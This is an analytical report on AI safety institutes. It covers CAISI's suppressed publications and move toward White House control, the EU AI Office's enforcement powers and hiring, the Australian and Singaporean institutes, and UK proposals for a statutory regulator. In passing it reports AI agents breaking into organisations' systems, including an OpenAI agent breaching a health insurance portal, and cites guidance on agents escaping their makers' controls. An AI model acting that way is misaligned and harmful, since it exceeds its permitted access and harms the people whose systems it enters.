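CAISI had little influence over that summer's largest decision about a frontier model, even though its own department made it. On 12 June, Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days earlier, and officials had reportedly briefed Fall on its abilities, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. In July the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new scheme for coordinating reports of security flaws, though Commerce took part.

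### What CAISI stopped publishing

On 9 June The Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the new order. CAISI would keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. One of the officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this account, which relied on unnamed sources. The instruction came amid growing concern that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

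A temporary pause is partly reasonable, since attackers can learn from a detailed report which model to use. But AISI had published its findings on Mythos in April without revealing how to carry out an attack, and CAISI could have done something similar.

The pause was also narrower than many descriptions of it. AP wrote in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, but it had put out or contributed to at least five documents since the order:

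- 17 July: an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. It was about as good at hacking as an American model released four months earlier, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).
- 23 July: a joint assessment with AISI of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).
- 16 October: guidance, written with the NSA and CISA, on AI agents that break out of their makers' controls. It tells developers to expect agents to find and exploit security gaps frequently, according to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.
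- 28 October: a set of tests for dangerous chemistry, which the company Scale AI published through a partnership with CAISI, as reported in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
- 24 November: draft guidance on measuring how much AI adds to what people can do, open for comment until February (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)).

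There seems to be no new report whose main subject is an American model. The two July assessments evaluate Chinese models and use American ones for comparison. For example, CAISI and AISI tested Kimi K3 on the simulated corporate network that AISI had used to test Mythos. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

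The testers also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks. They tested the American models with safeguards switched off to measure their full abilities. That is a reasonable way to test hacking skill, but it leaves Americans with a government report on a Chinese model's safeguards and nothing comparable on the products most of them use. In September, the White House reportedly asked companies to keep new models from AISI, which put the other main source of such findings at risk.

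CAISI has also reportedly become less open about Chinese models in one respect. Khanna pointed to press reports that its latest evaluations no longer covered propaganda and censorship. The White House had asked for work on that subject in 2025, so it's unclear who would have wanted the omission. CAISI may have run short of people or time.

### Questions from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, was the first member of Congress to object in writing, at least among those whose letters are public. On 26 June he wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office. Budd (2026) supported the NSA's involvement but asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's reports had steered businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

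Three weeks later CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2. Budd's letter may have helped, but officials may never have meant the pause to cover Chinese models. CAISI had finished the assessment on 8 July, nine days before publication, which doesn't suggest much argument over whether to publish.

Three more letters followed in August:

- On 3 August five Democratic senators asked who decides whether a model is too dangerous, by what standards, and what part CAISI plays. Their letter, the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), calls the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked for an unclassified reply within 30 days.
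- On 5 August Jim Banks, a Republican senator, asked the Treasury Secretary about oversight of unreleased models, according to the Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026).
- On 13 August Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the missing web page and the blocked reports. He wanted answers by 1 September.

The administration doesn't appear to have published a reply to any of the four letters. In Bovens's terms, members of Congress could ask the officials who control CAISI for an explanation, but couldn't compel one by letter. Khanna is the senior Democrat on his committee, not its chair, so he can't summon a witness on his own authority.

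Between them, the letters went to six officials, which shows how unclear it was who was in charge. Budd wrote to the White House about CAISI's publications, Khanna wrote to Commerce about them, and Banks sent questions about unreleased models to the Treasury.

Congress has stronger powers than writing letters, including holding hearings, setting CAISI's budget and giving it duties by law. A president can start and redirect an office like CAISI, but only Congress can create an independent testing authority, as the Brennan Center points out.

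### Reporting to the White House

On 12 October The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said the move was needed because of poor coordination with Commerce, according to CNA. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If that is correct, the White House's involvement dates from about April, the month Burns left, and the order to stop publishing came partly from a man Commerce had already invited to help manage the institute.

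AP reported in November that officials at CAISI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former government officials, who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. The White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI. It is unclear whether the three officials have moved. CAISI was still publishing through NIST on 24 November.

Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit technology companies. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The White House also has a stake in the results, because it has promised "continued U.S. leadership" in AI and an alarming report on an American model would be awkward for it.

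Others think CAISI could gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to Trump. The events of June partly support them. CAISI had little say when its own department restricted Anthropic's models, and its independence was of little use if the decision-makers could ignore it. AISI's access to Downing Street has likewise helped it to be heard.

So far there is more evidence for the critics. One of the two officials due to supervise CAISI's people had already helped to stop its reports. Closeness to the White House doesn't seem to have brought CAISI more money, and the White House can't simply provide it, because Congress sets the regular budget. It is also unclear whether the president would listen to CAISI. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force, under the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate the government's work on AI. The other leaders he named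 came from the trade commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and none came from CAISI or Commerce.

The informality is itself a problem. If CAISI's staff take instructions from the White House while Lutnick remains formally responsible for them, he can tell Congress that a decision wasn't his, and the White House can refer questions back to Commerce. A formal transfer would at least make clear whom Congress should question. Kratsios and Cairncross both hold Senate-confirmed posts, so committees could reasonably expect them to testify.

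### CAISI's design and Trump's choices

Officials could do all this quickly because, as of July 2026, no law set out CAISI's duties. They did not need a vote in Congress to rename it, stop its reports or give its work to the NSA. CAISI also had a small budget and no power over companies, which made it easy to leave out of important decisions. Any president could have taken advantage of these weaknesses.

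The reasons for doing so were specific to this administration. Another president might not have been fighting Anthropic in court when Burns arrived, and might not have let the Treasury, Commerce and White House advisers compete for control of frontier models. A president in the same legal position who wanted public test results could have given CAISI a permanent director and asked Congress for more money.

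A law requiring CAISI to publish might have protected its publications, but it would have done less to protect the institute from neglect. Congress established the cybersecurity agency CISA by law in 2018, but it has lost nearly all its senior career officials under Trump and has had no Senate-confirmed head since he returned to office.

AISI has no law of its own either, and British ministers have changed its remit and its department about as quickly. Ministers have limited power to dismiss civil servants, so they would find it harder to do what the White House reportedly did to Burns. But AISI has no duty to publish its results, and a minister could probably stop its reports with a single instruction.

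## How other countries built their institutes

Most governments that followed Britain and America put their institutes inside existing bodies, such as ministries, universities or research agencies, and spent far less on them than Britain does. Only the European Union gave its body, the AI Office, legal power to make companies hand over their models. The table shows the latest public figures, though some for the smaller institutes are plans or opening budgets.

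| Institute | Home and leadership | Power over companies | Staff and budget | Published findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain (AISI) | Cabinet Office; Henry de Zoete, former political adviser | None | About 200 staff; £66 million a year | Some results for named models |
| EU AI Office | European Commission; Lucilla Sioli, Commission official | Can demand information and access, order a model's withdrawal and impose fines | 145 staff; €46.5 million at the start | Guidance and codes of practice; joint tests |
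| Japan | Information technology agency; Akiko Murakami, formerly of IBM Japan and the insurer Sompo Japan | None | About 23 staff | Joint tests |
| South Korea | State electronics research institute | None | At least 30 staff and 10 to 20 billion won a year planned | Joint tests |
| Singapore | Research centre at Nanyang Technological University | None | S$10 million a year | Joint tests |
| Canada | Industry department, with the research organisation CIFAR as a partner | None | C$50 million over five years | Joint tests |
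| France | Existing public bodies that share the work | None | No confirmed figure | Joint tests |
| India | Technology ministry, with universities and companies as partners | None | About 200 million rupees to start | Unclear |
| Australia | Industry department; Kate Conroy, philosopher and air force AI specialist | None | A$29.9 million over four years | Joint tests |

China has a similar institute, according to The Indian Express, but it was not a founding member of the international network through which most of the others run joint tests.

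### The EU AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office by a decision of January 2024, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). The office enforces the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three powers over the makers of general-purpose models that took effect on 2 August 2026:

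1. The office can require a company to supply documents and information, including about how it trained a model.
2. If that isn't enough, or if a panel of independent scientists raises an alarm, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can demand access for this purpose, including to source code.
3. If it finds a breach of the law or a serious risk, it can order the company to fix the problem. In an extreme case it can order the company to withdraw the model from the European market.

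The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Christoph calculates that 3 per cent would be more than €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. A company can also be fined for refusing to provide information or access, according to *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* on the Croatian news site tportal.

The office still prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues". The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these as the first tool of choice, with formal powers kept for cases where they fail. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's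 First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some requests concerned safety, security and outside testing. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data.

AISI gets training information only if a company volunteers it, so the AI Office has an advantage there. But in the months before the powers took effect, the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026). AISI had tested Mythos in April simply because Anthropic agreed.

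The AI Office's new powers may not guarantee it access to models either. The AI Act covers models on the European market, and a company can keep a model off that market. If Anthropic was right in September that no organisation outside the United States had Mythos 5.1, the AI Office didn't have it a month after gaining the right to demand access.

### Hiring experts under EU staff rules

The AI Office recruits in almost the opposite way to AISI. In the summer of 2026 it invited applications for about 40 contract posts, which it expects to fill during 2027 if it gets the money. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) shows what a specialist in breaking model safeguards has to do to get one:

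1. Be a citizen of an EU country, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of a second.
2. Register in the EU's recruitment database and also fill in the AI Office's own form.
3. Wait for a vacancy. The office then searches the applications for the "best matches".
4. Pass a computer-based multiple-choice test and, usually, an interview.
5. Accept a one-year contract, which the office can extend to a total of six years.

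The Commission can invite candidates to take the test without committing to hire any of them. The first contract lasts one year, compared with two years for AISI's usual exceptional appointment, but a good recruit could eventually stay for six years without a special exemption.

The EU AI Office also pays less than AISI. Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found adverts offering between $55,000 and $120,000, about £41,000 to £89,000 at the exchange rate The New York Times used for AISI's salaries. Staff pay little tax, so the gap in take-home pay is smaller. The article also reports that hiring took several months and that some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office faced political pressure to balance the EU's 27 nationalities, whereas AISI can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs.

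Senior posts took longest to fill. The safety unit, which oversees the most advanced models, had no permanent head from the office's launch in June 2024 until December 2025, when Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission had chosen Matthieu Delescluse. He is a career official who had worked on telecommunications policy and mobile roaming charges. According to tportal, he has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

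The office also needed a lead scientific adviser. Applications closed in December 2024, but Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*, reported the following May that the Commission had received "dozens" and appointed no one. Petropoulos and Reddel, in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*, urged the Commission not to choose an insider, arguing that technical experts would be less willing to join an office without a strong scientist in charge. In August 2026, about 20 months after the deadline, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced that an outsider, Oxford computer science professor Alessandro Abate, had the job.

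Even so, the European Commission's AI Office has hired capable people. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, and its safety unit attracted researchers from Oxford, Google and AISI. The Commission told a member of the European Parliament that most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, as Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

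The bigger problem is that the safety team is so small. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports, citing a Commission official, that the team had 38 people. Other counts that year ranged from 36 to "over 40". The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the whole office, subject to the 2027 budget. Pour Demain, a think tank whose report Christoph cites, wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

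### Who can question the AI Office

Members of the European Parliament have pressed the Commission about the office's staff and powers. In May 2026, five of them from different political groups warned that the office lacked the resources for its tasks. People who work with AI companies can report violations to the office through a confidential channel.

The office's powers also make it answerable to courts, which have little to do with AISI. A company facing a large fine can challenge the decision in the EU's courts, and judges would then examine how the office reached it.

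The AI Office is not very open, however. The Commission hasn't named the companies that received its first questions about safety, and it withholds the names of most experts in the safety unit. Unlike AISI, it doesn't appear to have published its own test results for a named frontier model.

### Australia borrows the British model

Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, travelled to Australia in 2025 to meet government leaders. Olivia Shen, a researcher at the University of Sydney who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that the British institute had become a template for others. In November that year, the Australian government announced its own institute.

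Like the UK's AISI, Australia's AI Safety Institute sits inside a government department, employs technical specialists, works with its country's signals intelligence agency and has agreements with frontier AI companies. It advises regulators but isn't one itself.

The first general manager, Kate Conroy, started in May 2026. She has a doctorate in philosophy and kept her existing role leading the Royal Australian Air Force's work on responsible AI. ABC News reported that she had helped introduce an AI system on a military aircraft and had written a framework for governments' use of AI that became a national standard. At the time, she was the institute's only confirmed staff member.

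That same week, on 25 May, Britain and Australia signed an agreement between their institutes. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the two will research emerging risks together and develop common good practice for testing. The agreement also allows for staff exchanges. But the Australian institute was still "being established", according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). In July the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* referred to the institute's "recent establishment", so it presumably opened in the weeks between. Britain will probably provide most of the expertise for the first year or two.

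Australia's institute has a much smaller budget than AISI, at about A$7.5 million a year. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, compared four institutes and put AISI's 2025 funding settlement at about A$460 million. That would last three years and eight months at AISI's current rate of spending, or around A$125 million a year, roughly 17 times the Australian institute's budget.

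Australia's institute also has a wider job than Britain's. Britain dropped bias from its institute's priorities in 2025, but the Australian government wants its own to study both the abilities of frontier models and the harm that ordinary AI products do to people now. Toby Walsh, a leading Australian AI researcher, told ABC News that giving meaningful advice with that level of funding would be "the big challenge". A small team could easily spend all its time on scams and discrimination and have nobody left to test a model like Mythos, or spend it all on testing models and neglect current harms.

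By November 2026 the Australian government had decided that an institute without powers wasn't enough. An OpenAI agent had breached a government health insurance portal in June, and the government did not learn of it until September. Ministers then announced a separate AI safety regulator, as Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports. The regulator could penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models, and the institute would carry out the checks. The rules would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to the Associated Press's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

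This is a sharp change of direction for a government that had earlier abandoned plans for a central AI regulator and chosen to rely on existing ones. The new legislation isn't due in parliament until 2027, and its details could change. Legal access to models would be of limited use to an institute with too few testers, and the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has already asked where the government will find people able to do the testing.

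### Singapore uses a university

Singapore turned an existing university centre into its AI safety institute. The Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University opened in June 2022 and took on the role in May 2024. It works with the government agency that oversees the technology and media industries.

Singapore spends S$10 million a year on its converted research centre, about A$11 million in the ADM+S Centre's comparison, which is more than Australia spends on its new institute. Singapore's centre also had nearly two years to establish itself before it was asked to be a safety institute. A university can hire researchers through its normal academic channels without asking a civil service regulator for an exemption.

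Basing the centre at a university has drawbacks. AISI's staff are civil servants, which probably makes it easier for them to work with the intelligence agencies than it is for university staff, and a company might hesitate to give a university access to an unreleased model. It may also be less clear who is responsible for a poor test. A minister can explain why the government funds the centre, but might reasonably refer questions about its methods to the university. However, academics are used to publishing their methods and having outsiders criticise them.

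Japan and France also relied on existing bodies. Japan put its institute inside an information technology agency, under a council and a steering committee. The institute's executive director came from IBM's Japanese arm and an insurance company, which avoids the most obvious conflict of interest in testing models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### What other countries copied

Testing has spread most easily. AISI gives away its Inspect software, so a new institute can start with working tools and spend its money on staff.

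At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to connect their institutes through an international network. Its members now include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea and Australia, and AISI coordinates it. In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The members run tests together. One exercise, in July 2025, examined whether AI agents could leak private data, commit fraud or help with cyberattacks. Another checked how models behave in different languages. Multilingual testing suits a network because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and no single institute has testers who speak every language.

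The network could also help hold its members accountable. If Japanese and British testers got different results from the same model, each would have a reason to ask the other why. But a member can ignore the question, and British MPs have no right to see what the institutes tell each other in private.

Staff have also moved between institutes without a formal exchange. Friederike Grosse-Holz went from AISI to the AI Office's safety unit, and at least two people went from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, according to Transformer. Such moves spread knowledge of testing methods, but they also let richer institutes take staff from poorer ones.

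AISI's funding, hiring exemptions and access to the Prime Minister have not spread in the same way. The AI Office answers to a commissioner through the Commission's technology department, Australia's institute belongs to an industry department, and Singapore's is part of a university. None of the three appears to have anything like AISI's permission to hire groups of specialists without ranking all the applicants.

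### Does a technical institute need to be like a startup?

The best evidence that AISI's design works is the contrast with the EU's AI Office in Brussels. By August 2025, AISI had about 90 technical staff, while the AI Office still had no scientific adviser and no permanent head of safety. People who could have worked at either had reason to choose AISI.

But AISI and the AI Office differed in too many other ways to credit the startup model for AISI's faster hiring. AISI began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. It could pay more and hire from almost anywhere in the world, and it was in a city where many AI researchers already lived. The AI Office's slow hiring is a much better argument for speeding up recruitment competitions than for skipping them.

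hey.paris, a personal blog that compares the institutes, makes a more specific argument: Inspect exists because Britain hired software engineers who could build it, and Australia must decide whether it wants a research organisation or a "policy shop". That seems right. Still, what mattered was hiring engineers, and a university or an ordinary department can do that if it has the money. Singapore already had a research centre to build on.

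None of this shows which institute is best at finding dangers. The available comparisons mostly count staff and money because those are easy to count. AISI's published tests show that it can do demanding technical work, but not whether a team of the same size in Singapore or Brussels would have found more. The joint exercises don't show which institute is best either, because they are meant to improve the members' methods rather than rank them.

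In a fair comparison, several institutes would test the same model for the same number of days, without conferring, to see which weaknesses each one found. The international network could organise this fairly cheaply with a model that anyone can download, but it doesn't appear to have done so.

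## Proposals for a legal basis and a separate regulator

Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for frontier AI companies more than two years before Australia announced its regulator. Labour has been in government since July 2024 and has not introduced a bill to create those rules.

### What became of the 2024 promise

According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for voluntary testing before release. The committee asked the next government to name the companies that had refused, since refusing broke their agreement at the Bletchley Park summit. Ministers don't appear to have published any names.

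Labour's manifesto that summer promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", as quoted in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025). That November, Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, told a Financial Times conference that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but don't run from day to day. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* describes the government as drafting a bill on frontier AI and public safety.

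The bill never appeared. City AM's *Kendall faces tough test to rescue UK’s broken AI policy* reported that ministers had repeated the promise in the King's Speech and at London Tech Week but hadn't published even a consultation by the time Kyle left the job in September 2025. The LabourList article gave "competing priorities" as the reason.

Ministers then made the promise conditional. Westminster Brief's *AI Superintelligence* (2026) records that the government told the Lords in February 2026 that it would legislate "where necessary" but carefully. In April Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, wrote that the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build up evidence (Parallel Parliament). Regulation at the point of use suits an AI tool that helps a hospital read scans, because a health regulator can check how the hospital uses it.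 But it works badly for the models the manifesto had singled out, which any criminal could use for hacking.

In a June debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer complained of "regulatory squeamishness", which in Britain the peer attributed to a fear of harming growth. In August, Narayan told Reuters that he would consider compulsory testing if it began to seem useful, according to ITPro's *Reports*.

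Pressure grew in September, after AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* gave it little chance, because it lacked government support and backbenchers' bills rarely become law. In the Lords, Tim Clement-Jones proposed a power to shut down a malfunctioning model in an emergency. According to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026), the Cabinet Office replied that the country "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model in Britain wouldn't stop people developing or misusing it elsewhere. This is true, but it doesn't explain why ministers shouldn't be able to shut down a model running in a British data centre.

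Narayan then told Labour's conference that he wouldn't "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a technology lawyer, John Buyers, who thought this overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, but that is different from a ban. The argument also doesn't apply to models that American companies train in the United States and sell to British customers, which are most of what AISI tests.

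In his October speech Narayan said "we will legislate wherever necessary", but he did not say how he would decide what was necessary. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that stronger protections would only be "considered", changes to a cyber security bill "explored" and the reporting of near misses "looked at", with no timetable and no new regulatory power. She added that compulsory reporting might apply only to the victims of an incident, such as a hospital or a water company, and not to the company whose AI caused it. Her criticism seems fair, although it was reasonable for Narayan to start with the cyber bill, because it was already in the Lords and amending it would be much quicker than starting again.

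### The committee's plan

Five weeks later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published a far more definite plan in *Guardrails for growth*. The MPs called AISI's work "invaluable" but pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee access to a model, disclosure of incidents, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. They found ten gaps in Britain's safeguards:

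1. Nobody has defined which harms are unacceptable or how much risk is too much.
2. No public body has a legal right of access to models.
3. Nobody independent has to verify a company's safety claims.
4. Companies face too few controls on training, on using a model internally and on keeping it inside its test environment.
5. They don't have to produce evidence of safety before a release.
6. They don't have to report incidents or near misses.
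7. No one can order a company to restrict or halt deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as a model that anyone can download.
9. People harmed by AI lack adequate routes to redress, and it is unclear who is liable.
10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

A right of access for AISI would close the second gap and help with the third. Most of the other gaps would remain even if AISI saw every model on the day its training finished.

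The committee therefore wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI. According to SCL, the Society for Computers & Law, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training or testing, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service whose risks its maker can't control. A company would need a new assessment whenever a model's abilities, safeguards or uses changed materially.

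Under this plan, ministers decide how much risk is acceptable, AISI supplies the technical evidence, and the regulator enforces the limits. Suppose ministers forbid the release of any model that can take over a well-defended corporate network by itself. AISI tests a new model and reports that it can, and the regulator orders the company not to release it. MPs can question the minister if the limit was foolish, AISI if the test was careless, or the regulator if it ignored the result, whereas at present no one in government has to justify the release of a model.

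The division would be less clear in practice. For example, Mythos took over AISI's simulated network in April, but that network had no active defenders. Someone would have to decide whether that result breaches a limit on attacking well-defended networks, and AISI's view would probably settle it. That would give AISI much more power than the phrase "technical evidence" suggests. Ministers would also have a reason to set lenient limits, because they want investment from the companies being regulated.

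The ten gaps all concern companies, not how outsiders could check AISI's own work. But according to SCL, the committee also wants companies, citizens and MPs to be able to find out who chose each limit, what evidence supports it and how to contest it. A company that lost hundreds of millions of pounds because of an order to delay a release would dispute the test behind the order, and AISI would have to defend its methods in far more detail than any MP has yet asked for.

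The government doesn't appear to have replied to the report. The best guide to its thinking is the statement 10 Downing Street issued after Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee on 30 November. He called for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. Both ideas are close to the committee's. But at home he only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with testing.

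The only bill Burnham promised to pass was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would require serious cyberattacks to be reported within 24 hours. It covers essential services, data centres and IT providers, so Polo's complaint from October still applies. Burnham has acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be enough, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026). He hasn't said what would replace it.

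### Four options

Ministers could keep AISI as it is and publish rules for it, give it a statutory basis and a right of access, turn it into an arm's-length body, or set up a regulator beside it. They could also combine some of these options. The table shows how each would probably affect AISI's own accountability and what Britain might lose.

| Option | Duty to explain | Questioning | Judgement | Consequences | Likely loss |
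|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present form with published rules | AISI explains any departure from its rules | Same questioners, with something definite to ask about | Outsiders can compare conduct with the rules | Embarrassment or a minister's intervention | Little speed; some companies may dislike disclosure |
| Statute and right of access | Legal duty to report to Parliament | MPs ask about legal duties; courts hear disputes | Judges rule on whether AISI acted lawfully | AISI can lose in court; companies that refuse access break the law | Some company trust; time spent on disputes |
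| Arm's-length body | Its own annual report and accounts | Its head answers for it, not for a minister | Board, auditors and MPs judge it apart from a department | Minister can replace the chair | Months of reorganisation; closeness to Downing Street |
| Separate regulator | AISI justifies its findings to the regulator | Specialists at the regulator can press AISI | Regulator and courts decide whether the evidence is good enough | Regulator rejects weak tests and restricts companies | Candour; specialists, whom both bodies would want |

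AISI could easily adopt rules on what it publishes, starting next month. It could commit to publishing a list of the models it has tested, the number of staff and days it spent on each, and its policy on staff holding shares in AI companies or taking jobs with them. But the rules would last only as long as ministers wanted them to, and they would not improve AISI's access to models.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest making the present form less dependent on access by having AISI help build a British industry of firms that test AI. AISI would help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service would certify firms that met them. More people outside government could then judge AISI's methods. But ministers think this industry could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, and an institute that had to promote it might be slow to report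 that the firms' tests were poor.

A statute would protect AISI from sudden moves like the one in July 2026, when its parent department was only three years old, as Ball points out. But it need not give AISI any power over companies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports on a June 2026 draft that would write the American institute, CAISI, into law and authorise $100 million a year for it, about ten times its regular budget. CAISI's guidelines would still be voluntary, though large developers would have to report critical safety incidents. The draft would stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, so Americans might get a better-funded institute but fewer binding rules.

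A right of access needs a penalty for refusal, and AISI would become partly a regulator if it imposed the penalty itself. It could avoid this by asking a court to order a company to comply.

The LabourList article goes further and proposes making AISI the regulator, since it already has the experts. In YouGov polling that City AM cited in 2025, three-quarters of the public supported giving AISI regulatory powers and 96 per cent wanted audits of powerful AI systems, though figures that high usually mean the question didn't mention a cost. Using AISI would be the fastest way to get a competent regulator, but the people who ran a test would also decide whether it was good enough to justify a ban.

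As an arm's-length body, AISI would be freer to tell MPs that a minister had ignored its findings. It might also be exempt from the civil service recruitment rules, depending on how Parliament set it up. That would speed up hiring but end the Civil Service Commission's oversight, which is some of the best oversight AISI is under.

Parliament has already given the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) a strong legal basis. Under the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, ARIA may give particular weight to research that has a high risk of failure, and ministers can't dissolve it for ten years. The Comptroller and Auditor General audits its accounts. But a statute can also make a body harder for the public to question. Parliament left ARIA outside the Freedom of Information Act because ministers argued that answering requests would burden a small, fast-moving body.

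The case for exempting ARIA from freedom of information law was debatable, and it would be much weaker for AISI. When an ARIA project fails, the public mostly loses money. If AISI wrongly reports that a model gives no useful help with weapons, ministers may leave people unprotected. AISI can already withhold state secrets and commercially sensitive information under the existing law, and it has handled information requests since it opened without obviously slowing down. ARIA's ten-year protection from dissolution would be more useful to it. A statute doesn't seem to settle conflicts of interest, since it took public letters from MPs to bring about the resignation of ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford.

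The Joint Committee on Human Rights and the business committee both want a separate regulator, but of different kinds. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights focus mostly on harms that AI already causes, such as profiling of prisoners that disproportionately affects Black and minority ethnic people. Their *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* calls for a single AI regulator, with heavier obligations for riskier systems. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, object that one body could lack the specialist knowledge to oversee AI in fields as different as healthcare and legal services. They are probably right, but their objection applies less to the business committee's regulator, which would concentrate on high-risk systems.

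Either regulator would have to recruit from the small group of people who can test a frontier model. If it paid AISI's rates, it would probably hire many of them from AISI. On ordinary civil service pay, it might not be able to hire anyone who could tell when AISI was wrong.

### Would companies still talk to AISI?

Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily share details of their safeguards with AISI, and they benefit when it finds weaknesses they can fix. If those weaknesses could lead to a fine or a ban, the companies' lawyers would want to approve every document, and engineers who now explain where a safeguard is fragile might wait for AISI to find out for itself. A law can force a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily force its staff to be helpful, so Britain's tests could get worse even if its legal right to run them became stronger.

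Aviation has dealt with a similar problem for decades by keeping investigation separate from punishment. In Britain, the Air Accidents Investigation Branch investigates crashes, while the Civil Aviation Authority licenses pilots and airlines. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. The investigators can still demand evidence, and anyone who receives a safety recommendation from them has 90 days to say what they will do about it or why they will do nothing.

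A jet crashed onto a road at the Shoreham air show in 2015, killing 11 people. In 2016 the High Court let the police have film from cockpit cameras but not the statements the pilot had given to investigators. The film existed whether or not anyone cooperated, but future pilots might not speak freely if the police could read what they said.

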